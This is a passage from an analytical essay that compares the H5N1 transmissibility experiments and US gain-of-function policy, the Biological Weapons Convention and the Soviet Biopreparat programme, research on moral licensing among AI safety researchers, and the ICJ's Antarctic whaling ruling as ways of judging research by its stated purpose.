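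Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In the same statement, they defended the research as safe and important. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause until January 2013, when they declared that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to restart them, much as Anthropic could drop its own pledge to pause.

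### Benefit, risk, alternatives and consent

Under the doctrine of double effect, the experiments resemble building a capable AI model to study it. The researchers needed a transmissible virus to get their result but did not need anyone to catch it. Whether the work was justified therefore depends mostly on whether its expected benefits were proportionate to its risks.

The most solid benefit of the experiments was the warning that H5N1 could acquire a dangerous ability, which some experts had doubted. But scientists needed to show this only once, so it does little to justify repeating the work with other strains. The benefit for monitoring is real but smaller. Public health agencies consult lists of worrying mutations when they assess a new strain, but they test few of the world's infected birds, often late, and a mutation's effect can depend on the rest of the virus. The benefit for vaccines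 is the least certain, because developers can make trial vaccines from natural strains.

Wain-Hobson thinks the benefits were "smoke". He argues that such work could never predict the next pandemic. This is his stronger point, because the defence of the experiments relied on their helping people to stay ahead of nature. He also notes that the next new pandemic after the experiments came from a coronavirus, not from H5N1. That proves little, because a country that prepares for an earthquake and then has a flood has not necessarily wasted its effort.

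Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that funded the bird flu research, defended it in 2012. Wain-Hobson quotes him as arguing that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature, and that the need to stay ahead of that threat was a primary reason for an apparently risky experiment. But a large natural risk does not by itself justify adding a smaller one. The research should be judged by whether it reduces the natural risk by more than the risk it adds.

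Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic is 1% a year, and that the research adds a 0.02% chance a year of an equally deadly pandemic from a laboratory. Although the natural pandemic is 50 times as likely, the research does twice as much harm as good if it prevents only 1% of the deaths from a natural pandemic, because each year it prevents an expected 0.01% of a pandemic's deaths and adds 0.02%. If it prevents 5% of the deaths from a natural pandemic, it does two and a half times as much good as harm.

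Experts disagree enormously about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the danger from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus. They put the chance of a worker becoming infected at about 0.2% and the chance of such an infection spreading widely at 5% to 60%, which together give roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic. They thought a pandemic might kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, so at 0.1% the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work.

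Fouchier replied that average laboratories were not a good comparison for his, which had extra containment and vaccinated staff. He calculated that his work would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years, a rate lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of more than three million. His laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but nobody can have evidence for a figure that low. The chance that his calculation left something out, such as a mislabelled sample, is far greater than one in 33 billion. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that its staff had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

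Researchers could have pursued some of the aims more safely by collecting more samples from birds, comparing the genes of natural strains, studying parts of the virus that cannot cause an infection, or working on vaccines against many kinds of flu. None of these methods would have shown directly that a whole H5N1 virus could spread through the air between mammals. A funder who thought this demonstration essential could therefore defend the first experiments, but would have much more trouble defending later ones meant mainly to improve monitoring or vaccines.

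Laboratory workers can accept a danger in return for a salary and a career, but a pandemic would reach billions of people who had never heard of the experiments and had no say in them. Those people might not share the benefits equally either. In late 2006, Indonesia, where H5N1 had killed many people, stopped sharing virus samples for a time because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

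The first demonstration therefore had a plausible but incomplete justification. It answered an important question that safer methods could not, but the researchers and their funder went ahead without an independent estimate of the risk. The case for continuing to make such viruses is much weaker.

### From a funding pause to a ban

US policy was moving in the same direction, slowly and with reversals. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review projects involving any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In October 2014, after the H5N1 shipment and other accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it is harmless.

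The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review of projects that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Among other conditions, a project's benefits had to justify its risks, and there had to be no safer method that would work equally well. These conditions were close to a proper proportionality test, but the department did not publish its reviews. It approved new H5N1 experiments by the Kawaoka and Fouchier groups without announcing the decision, which *Science* made public in February 2019.

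The government published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and stopped federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other support for it.

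The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, replacing the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The policy lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, or helping it resist vaccines and treatments. Research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them and could seriously harm society.

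| Research | Status under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal funding |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society | Federal funding possible if an independent board finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Life sciences research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or individuals of concern | No federal funding |
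| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Federal funding possible after an assessment of the risk |
| Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern |
| Privately funded research | Not banned, but institutions with federal life sciences grants must report dangerous or potentially dangerous work |

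The policy's wording covers both a project's aim and its effects, whereas Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the aim alone. A virologist therefore cannot escape the ban by saying that she made a virus more transmissible only to help vaccine developers. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. This seems right, since those experiments were designed to change how the virus spreads.

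Ordinary medical studies are harder to judge. Suppose a company with a federal grant wants to know how easily a bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic. Doctors need the answer, but resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so whether the policy covers the study depends on whether it could seriously harm society. According to a footnote in the policy, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the footnote doesn't specify how much that contribution should count. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund.

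Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either gain-of-function category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy could stop work needed against infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, as saying that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk a ban. Safer facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

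The July policy governs in late 2026, but agencies cannot fully apply it until they have issued their own guidance and set up the review board. Until then, the 2025 suspension continues, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that all projects already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused. The board was due by 18 October. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy without mentioning any agency guidance or an end to the suspension. It repeats the government's admission that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

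### A treaty that permits work by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, takes almost the opposite approach to the July policy, restricting biological agents by their purpose instead of listing forbidden experiments. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A separate clause forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

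Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. Protective purposes include developing masks, detectors and other defences. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the bacteria are the same. The drafters based the rule on purpose because a ban on the bacteria would have stopped medical research, and a fixed list would have missed any agent that scientists invented later.

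The drawback is that inspectors cannot directly observe purpose. They can count fermentation tanks, but manufacturers use similar tanks to make antibiotics and animal feed. The quantity of a pathogen is a better clue, because a vaccine trial does not need tonnes of anthrax. But bacteria multiply, so a government can keep a small stock for apparently peaceful reasons and grow a large one later. The treaty also does not list research among the forbidden activities, which makes the early stages of a weapons programme especially hard to distinguish from defensive research.

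Open societies have this problem too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the US Central Intelligence Agency had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. The Pentagon was also planning to reproduce a type of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal. Some arms-control experts thought the bomb, at least, broke the treaty. A foreign government that discovered the bomb could reasonably have concluded the same.

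The treaty has no inspectors to settle such questions. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories, but many do not file them and nobody checks the ones that are filed. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories.

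### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. In April 1974, eleven months before the treaty took effect, it created Biopreparat, formally a civilian organisation. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five main institutes for military research, as well as plants that could make either civilian or military products. It did make medicines and vaccines, which made its cover more believable. Its military scientists developed weapons, including strains that resisted antibiotics. In the 1950s, the Soviet government had similarly hidden wartime weapons plants inside new civilian factories.

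Western governments had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons, found that explanation plausible during the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. These locations fell along a narrow line downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the anthrax had come through the air.

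Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat began with two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of its institutes in Leningrad until 1989, when he defected to Britain and reported that the programme was ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, was a doctor and Biopreparat's first deputy director. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

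Some details of Alibek's account are open to doubt. He published his memoir in 1999, when he was working in American biodefence and had an interest in people taking the threat seriously. Some of his production figures and his claims about later Russian work rest largely on his word. But the two men agreed that the programme was very large and offensive, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued in breach of the treaty. Soviet papers, including a memorandum that the Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent to Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1990, also show that the country's leaders discussed it.

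Below the leadership, what people knew depended on their clearance. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose 2012 history of the Soviet programme draws on documents and interviews with former scientists, describe layers of cover stories that insiders called legends. Outsiders and many junior employees heard that an institute worked on vaccines or products for farming. Some with higher clearance heard that the secret work was a defence against foreign weapons. A smaller group knew that the work was meant for attack. Pasechnik and Alibek belonged to this group, because they could not have managed the work without knowing its purpose.

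A technician who believed she was helping to make a vaccine was not a covert cooperator, and she was complicit only if she ignored clear signs that the work had another purpose. Alibek was at least a formal cooperator and probably a joint wrongdoer, since he helped run the programme and shared its aim. But at the time he saw his work as protecting his country. In his memoir he recalls that when he was a young recruit, a KGB officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons but that the Americans were secretly breaking it, and he believed the officer.

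Even if the officer had been right, Alibek's work would have violated the treaty, because building weapons in order to retaliate is not a protective purpose under it. But Alibek's account shows how scientists in a secret programme can sincerely believe its justification. They could not look up what American laboratories were doing or ask a foreign colleague, so they had to rely on what they were told by people who needed them to keep working.

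### Differences that an outsider could look for

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used its AI models for worrying biological work. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody could tell from the reported cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, which institutions they belonged to, who paid them, and whether their country had an active programme. Wain-Hobson replies that all five users had tried to hide their identities. That is suspicious, though someone might also hide because they feared losing access to a useful tool.

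The bird flu studies and Biopreparat differ on most of the points Koblentz would check. These differences are evidence about honesty, but they don't show whether the H5N1 experiments were worth the risk.

Publication is the easiest difference to see. Fouchier announced his result at a conference before any journal had accepted it, and the dispute that followed was about his wish to publish too much. The board's original advice would have removed the details needed to repeat the experiments from the H5N1 papers, but readers would still have known who did the work, who paid for it and what they found. Biopreparat could publish harmless parts of its work but never its purpose, and it could not have revealed that much and stayed secret.

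The H5N1 researchers also faced scrutiny from journal editors, a government board and hostile virologists, who could embarrass them and in some cases changed what happened next. The review began too late and NIH had too much influence over it, but nobody gave the reviewers a false account of the project. Biopreparat, by contrast, tried to mislead the American and British experts who visited four of its sites in January 1991, and Alibek, by his own account, helped to organise the effort. The visitors still concluded that the work was offensive, partly because they saw test chambers that made little sense for vaccine research. Inspectors with access and expertise can therefore learn a good deal even when their hosts are uncooperative. But the military never opened its own laboratories to foreign inspectors, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the West never got clear evidence that the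 programme had ended.

An inspector can also compare the size of a project with its stated aim, as the International Court of Justice later did in a case about whaling. Fouchier and Kawaoka needed only small groups of ferrets and small amounts of virus to test whether H5N1 could spread through the air, and they stopped when they had an answer. Alibek said that the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in one wartime run. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, no vaccine programme would need that much. The plant's large tanks were strong evidence when combined with its equipment for drying and packing dangerous germs, which a maker of farm products does not need. The tanks alone would have proved little, since the plant's managers could claim to be making something else. This comparison works less well for early research, because a small team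 can study a weapon as easily as a vaccine.

Finally, an outsider can ask participants what their managers told them. Fouchier's staff knew which virus they were handling, what the experiment was meant to show and where the money came from. Many Biopreparat employees had been told false accounts of all three. Many FrontierMath contributors also didn't know about OpenAI's involvement, but Epoch had mostly left out that fact, while Biopreparat's managers invented explanations and adjusted them to each level of clearance. In December 1991, Alibek visited former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation, found that the Americans had abandoned them, and discovered how much of the explanation he had been given was false.

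## Moral licensing and what the experiments show

The KGB officer gave Alibek a reason to work on weapons, and Alibek believed it. Researchers can also find such reasons for themselves. For example, a researcher at an AI company might describe a project as safety work although it will mostly make models more capable. People often call this moral licensing, but that is only one possible explanation.

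In moral licensing, a researcher's earlier good deeds make her more willing to cut a corner now. In motivated reasoning, she wants the project to count as safety work and therefore finds the arguments for that conclusion stronger than they are. In what is often called noble-cause reasoning, she knows that calling the project safety work is misleading but thinks the good it will do excuses this.

Whether she is being honest depends on which explanation is right. The motivated reasoner believes what she says, so at worst she is safetywashing sincerely. The noble-cause reasoner is deceiving people, and if she also knows that the project serves a harmful end, she is a covert cooperator.

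### What would tell them apart

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the best-known licensing experiments. In one, 132 Princeton students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The best applicant was clearly a white man for some students, and a woman or a black man for others. The students then read about a second job, either selling cement to building contractors or policing in a town with a racist force, and rated whether it suited one sex or race better. On a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher scores favoured a man or a white person, students who could first pick a woman or a black man averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4. Picking the best applicant is very weak evidence that someone is unprejudiced, but the students seem to have treated it as proof.

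A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues is a good example of motivated reasoning. Pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, predicted what the judge had awarded, and then negotiated a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When students learned their roles before reading, the two sides' predictions were more than twice as far apart as when they learned them afterwards, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6%. Students earned a bonus for accurate predictions, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and their roles had apparently changed what they believed.

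*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* comes closest to noble-cause reasoning. Participants cheated more readily when a charity also benefited at no cost to them, and this had a larger effect than whether their partner was dishonest. Cheating helped the participants too, so for some of them the charity may have been only an excuse.

Each explanation predicts that a different change would make the AI researcher describe her project more honestly:

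| Explanation | What should make her more honest |
|---|---|
| Moral licensing | She has no recent good deed to look back on |
| Motivated reasoning | She classifies the project before learning which answer would benefit her |
| Noble-cause reasoning | The project no longer promises any benefit to safety |

One could also offer the researcher a reward for correctly predicting how independent experts would classify the project. A noble-cause reasoner knows it is capability research and would probably predict that the experts will call it that, while a motivated reasoner believes it is safety work and would predict that they will agree.

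Licensing is harder to detect this way because psychologists disagree about how it works. Some compare good deeds to credits that offset a later act the person knows is bad. Monin and Miller instead compare them to credentials, which make a doubtful act look innocent. If they are right, a researcher with a long record in safety might sincerely see her new project as more safety work, and would be hard to distinguish from a motivated reasoner.

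### How the licensing effect shrank

Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 licensing studies with 7,397 participants and found a modest average effect (d = 0.31). If one picks a person at random from each group, the one with the earlier good deed behaves worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

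The studies were small, averaging 81 people each. If researchers split 81 people into two groups and the true effect is 0.31, they have little more than a one in four chance of a statistically significant result, because the effect in their sample must be about 0.45 or more to be significant. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the effect, and averaging them will not remove the exaggeration.

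Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They began with a later and larger meta-analysis and fixed its errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that it had recorded as more than 3. One of their methods fits a line through the studies:

observed effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error is large for small studies and close to zero for very large ones. The slope *b* is positive if small studies report bigger effects, and *a* estimates the effect an extremely large study would find. This method gave a *d* of −0.05, meaning no licensing. A second method, which estimates how often nonsignificant results go unpublished, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

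Large replications also found little effect. In 2016 a group of laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with 3,134 people. In the original, students had rejected sexist statements about "most women" or milder ones about "some women" before judging whether the cement job suited a man. The replication found an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), the original researchers argued that the result that failed to replicate, a difference between men and women, was one their theory had never predicted. That is a fair point, and the main effect did replicate, but at about a sixth of its original size.

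The experiment with the five applicants replicated less well. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated it online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. In the version about race, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08. In the version about sex, it was between −0.38 and −0.50, so people who had been able to choose a woman first were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. Attitudes have changed since 2001, which might explain part of the reversal.

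One replication can fail for reasons of its own, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the whole literature. Doctoral students in a seminar at Berkeley each repeated one study online, with two and a half times the original number of participants and a plan they had registered in advance. The analysis covered 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
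|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good conduct led to more good conduct) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. If none of the 25 effects were real, we would expect about 0.6 significant results in each direction by chance. One clear case of licensing is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, while five cases of consistency are harder to explain by chance.

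### Whether it matters who is watching

Online replications might also miss licensing because nobody is watching the participants. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the average effect after correction for publication bias was about 0.5 when other people were clearly watching and about zero when participants were alone. The proposed explanation is that people relax once they have earned a good reputation with someone, because keeping a reputation takes less effort than gaining one.

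This would fit life in a laboratory, where colleagues know who has done what for safety, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its plausible range runs from 0 to 0.79. Observers were not randomly assigned to studies, so the studies that had them may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Monin and Miller had tested the same question and got a different answer. Some participants gave their second response to a new experimenter who did not know about their first choice. They favoured a white candidate almost as much (4.8) as participants who had the same experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than those without a credential (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work partly by reassuring people about themselves. But the experiment had 30 participants in three groups, too few to settle the matter.

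Researchers have seldom tested the self-image explanation directly. *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* notes that most studies infer how moral people feel from what they have just done, and that even the paper that introduced moral balancing did so. Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026), in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, still call the evidence mixed and point out that some studies let participants make the first moral choice while others assign it to them. This difference could matter a lot for AI researchers, because they chose to work on safety.

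### When good conduct leads to more of it

Long before anyone studied licensing, psychologists knew about the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, included such studies in a meta-analysis of 217 effects. When both requests were for help, such as volunteering or giving to charity, earlier good conduct increased later good conduct by 0.44 on a scale close to Cohen's d. They found reliable licensing only in studies where the second act was bad, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25.

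Ferguson and colleagues also criticise the earlier meta-analyses for including only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing. Excluding studies with the same design whose researchers had expected consistency biased the average towards licensing.

Experiments have produced conflicting results even when they used the same procedure. In a 2009 experiment, people who wrote about their own good qualities went on to give less to charity. In another experiment that year, the same kind of writing made people more helpful. A third team repeated the first experiment with many more participants and found that the writing made no difference.

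Psychologists have proposed several conditions to explain when each pattern occurs. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how a good deed reflects their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Donnelly and colleagues list other proposals, which predict licensing after recent good deeds and consistency after distant ones. They also predict licensing when a deed feels like progress towards a goal, but not when it feels like a commitment, and more licensing after deeds that require no sacrifice than after those that do.

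The condition about cost suggests that an AI researcher who gave up a large salary to work on safety would stay careful, while one who had only signed an open letter might relax. But the other conditions can predict either outcome for the same person. She can think of herself as someone who cares about safety, which should keep her consistent, or remember the safety test she ran last week, which should license her to be less careful. Unless someone measures which thought she had, the theory can explain whatever she does next. Many of the studies behind these conditions were also small, and Donnelly and colleagues say it is not well understood when each pattern occurs.

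### From individuals to organisations

Critics of AI companies usually apply the idea of moral licensing to organisations. In a field experiment first reported in 2017, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer gave money to charity. Those workers were about 20% more likely to shirk their main task, so a normal rate of 30%, for example, would rise to 36%. After running further versions of the experiment, List and Momeni thought licensing was the cause.

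List and Momeni decided at random which workers heard about the charity, so the difference is good evidence that the message changed behaviour, though it is less clear why. The workers had done nothing generous themselves, and some may have expected a charitable employer to be forgiving. They also had a brief job with a company they knew little about, while staff at an AI company stay for years and see the results of their work. The experiment therefore supports the limited worry that a company's good reputation can make its staff less careful. It did not test whether working for such a company makes people misdescribe dangerous research.

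In a 2013 study using records on 49 large American companies, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong found that companies with more socially responsible conduct later had more irresponsible conduct. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public.

This finding is closer to the accusation against AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence of a cause. A large company with many factories has more chances to do both good and harm, and journalists watch it more closely. Researchers can adjust for size and other differences, but they can't adjust for much with only 49 companies, and nobody assigned some of them to behave responsibly. A company that expects a scandal may also do good in advance to protect itself, in which case the expected harm causes the good deed. A lapse that follows good behavior doesn't show that the good behavior caused it. For example,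 competition is enough to explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Employees can also do wrong to help their organisation, for instance by hiding a product's faults. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a review of this research, reports that such acts can leave people feeling proud or entitled, and that these feelings are associated with less effort and more misconduct at work. The review treats this as licensing, even though the first act was itself wrong. A researcher might exaggerate a safety result to help her laboratory raise money, feel proud of having helped, and then be less honest about the next result. Noble-cause reasoning would explain the first exaggeration, and licensing would explain the later dishonesty. Much of this evidence is correlational, so people who already feel entitled may simply be more prone to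 both the first act and the later misconduct.

### What critics suspect about AI researchers

There appear to be no experiments on moral licensing among AI researchers, and no studies of whether AI laboratories behave worse after doing something for safety. The existing discussion is mostly argument on forums, where people who know the field offer hypotheses, most of them about motivated reasoning.

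The most common suspicion is about money. According to one forum post, many safety researchers work or used to work at AI companies and may profit if those companies grow, and a brief look at four funders of safety research found financial conflicts of interest at three. Conflicts at funders could do more damage than those of individual researchers, because funders are supposed to notice when a project does little for safety. If a funder's staff hold shares in an AI company, they may share the researcher's bias and so fail to correct it. One could test this by comparing how reviewers with and without such shares rate the same anonymous proposals.

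None of the three explanations applies when people are open about their self-interest. In one widely shared anecdote, a senior person at an AI start-up put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When asked why they worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". The person offered no argument that bias could have distorted. The forum post about money criticises an organisation whose director had said that he wanted faster AI partly for his own family's benefit, but also credits him for saying so. The author worries that other organisations think the same and keep quiet. If critics go after only the people who disclose such motives, others will learn not to disclose theirs.

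Another suspicion is that safety researchers favor more machine learning research because they enjoy it. Many of them trained in the field, they often conclude that doing more of it is the best way to make AI safe, and a pause would take away work they like. The Manhattan Project shows how one might detect such a motive. Many of its physicists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. When it became clear that Germany would not build one, Joseph Rotblat left, although he did not expect his departure to affect the project. Robert Wilson considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed and later regretted staying. Someone who continues with a new reason after the stated one disappears may have had another motive all along. They may also have found a better reason, so one such change proves little, though a series of them would be more suspicious.

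A third writer worries that people who care about safety and take capability jobs will feel pressure to tell themselves and others that their work is relevant to safety. This concerns the writer more than the possibility that they will speed up AI. Companies would fill up with worried people, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that somebody was dealing with the danger. The writer has seen this among environmental scientists, some of whom say they are working on climate change while studying the roots of an arbitrary species of tree. When asked how that would help, they describe a chain of steps, each of which might help with the next. Other environmental scientists had estimated their chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. An AI researcher could likewise say which failure her project addresses, how likely it is to succeed, and what result would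 make her stop calling it safety work.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the most cynical version of these claims. He wrote that many of his colleagues worry aloud that their work is not focused enough on catastrophic risk, and that some willingly give up credit for work they think matters. He added that people who only wanted enjoyable machine-learning work could easily find it elsewhere. He accepted that the conflicts of interest were real, but thought it more reasonable to doubt senior leaders. His account is good evidence that many researchers are sincere, but the students in the lawsuit experiment were apparently sincere too.

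### Why a biased researcher may still be right

None of this shows that a particular project is unjustified. If a researcher who owns shares in her company argues that its new model will help safety, the strength of her argument depends on its premises, not on who makes it. If she claims that a method reduces deception without improving general ability, other people can test the method, so her shares hardly matter.

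Biases matter more when a claim depends on judgement. Nobody can rerun history to find out how soon rivals would have developed RLHF, so readers have to give some weight to the estimator's judgement. An invented example shows how much a bias reduces that weight. Suppose half of all proposed projects are justified. An insider approves 95% of the justified projects and 60% of the unjustified ones, while an independent reviewer approves 80% of the justified projects and 20% of the unjustified ones.

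If the insider approves a project, the chance that it is justified rises from 50% to only 61%, compared with 80% if the reviewer approves it. If the insider rejects a project, the chance that it is unjustified is 89%, compared with 80% if the reviewer rejects it. A conflict of interest therefore makes a researcher's support for her own work weaker evidence and her criticism of it stronger evidence.

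Asking the researcher to try harder to be fair is unlikely to be enough. In later work on the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and her colleagues found that telling students about the bias did little to bring their predictions closer together, but having them list the weaknesses of their own case worked better. A laboratory could ask for such a list with every project it calls safety research, and give it to someone whose pay does not depend on how the project is judged.

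That person will have biases as well. A rival may want the project stopped, and a critic who has warned about AI for years may be reluctant to find the project harmless. A reviewer paid by the laboratory may hope to be hired again. It would help to choose reviewers with different interests and have them commit to a standard before they learn whose project it is or what the result was. They also need the researcher's figures. Because Christiano published his estimates for RLHF, a critic could dispute the assumptions one at a time without deciding whether Christiano was biased.

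## How a court, a funder and a proposed compute limit draw the line

A reviewer who commits to a standard in advance still has to choose one. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, applied one in 2014 when it decided whether Japan was really killing whales for science. The US National Science Foundation wrote another to decide which proposals could get AI safety grants. In November 2026 two researchers proposed a definition of capability work that governments or companies could use to limit the computing power devoted to it.

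### Whales killed for research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which administers the whaling treaty of 1946, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero. Article VIII of the treaty still let a government permit its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began an Antarctic research programme in the first season after the ban applied to it, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it started a larger programme called JARPA II. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the science was a disguise for commercial whaling.

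In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice first considered whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and found that it broadly did, because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The court then considered whether the killing was *for purposes of* that research, by checking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

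The judges expected Japan to explain the objective basis for the permits it had issued. They did not ask whether the programme's aims were important, whether JARPA II was the best way to achieve them, or what Japanese officials privately wanted. If an official also hoped to keep whalers in work, that would not disqualify the programme, but it could not justify killing more whales than the research needed. The treaty let Japan sell the meat to pay for the research, but not kill extra whales to raise money.

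### What the figures showed

The judges accepted that researchers sometimes have to kill whales, since nobody can examine the stomach contents or internal organs of a living one. But Japan could not show that anyone had studied whether skin samples, satellite tags or sighting surveys could replace some of the killing. When a judge asked for such a study, Japan cited a one-page summary of a disagreement from 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007 about the earlier programme. Part of the 2007 paper's case for lethal methods was that they could recover the cost of the research.

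JARPA II had an annual target of 850 minke whales, give or take 10%, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The earlier programme had aimed for about 400 minke whales in its later years and no fin whales or humpbacks. Japan said it needed the increase because it now wanted to model how the three species compete for food.

Japan's researchers had calculated how many whales they would need for each measurement. These are some of their figures for detecting a fall in the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant, starting from 90%:

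| Yearly fall to detect | Whales per year over 6 years | Whales per year over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the study period cuts the number of whales needed each year to about an eighth, because a steady fall adds up to a larger change and the researchers have more years of data. To detect a yearly fall of 1.5%, they would have to kill 3,978 whales over six years but only 1,044 over twelve. They chose the six-year period and recommended 663 to 1,617 whales a year for this measurement.

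The judges objected that Japan had hardly explained its choices, although those choices consistently led to a total of about 850. They did not say which row or column was right. Australia claimed that Japan had picked 850 first and then "retro-fitted" the calculations, and the judges thought the missing explanations supported this claim. Japan's expert witness called the six-year period arbitrary. He also thought funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

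The targets for fin whales and humpbacks were too small. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 131 of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but they planned to take 50 of each. They also planned to study these species over 12 years and minke whales over six, although the model of competition required data on all three.

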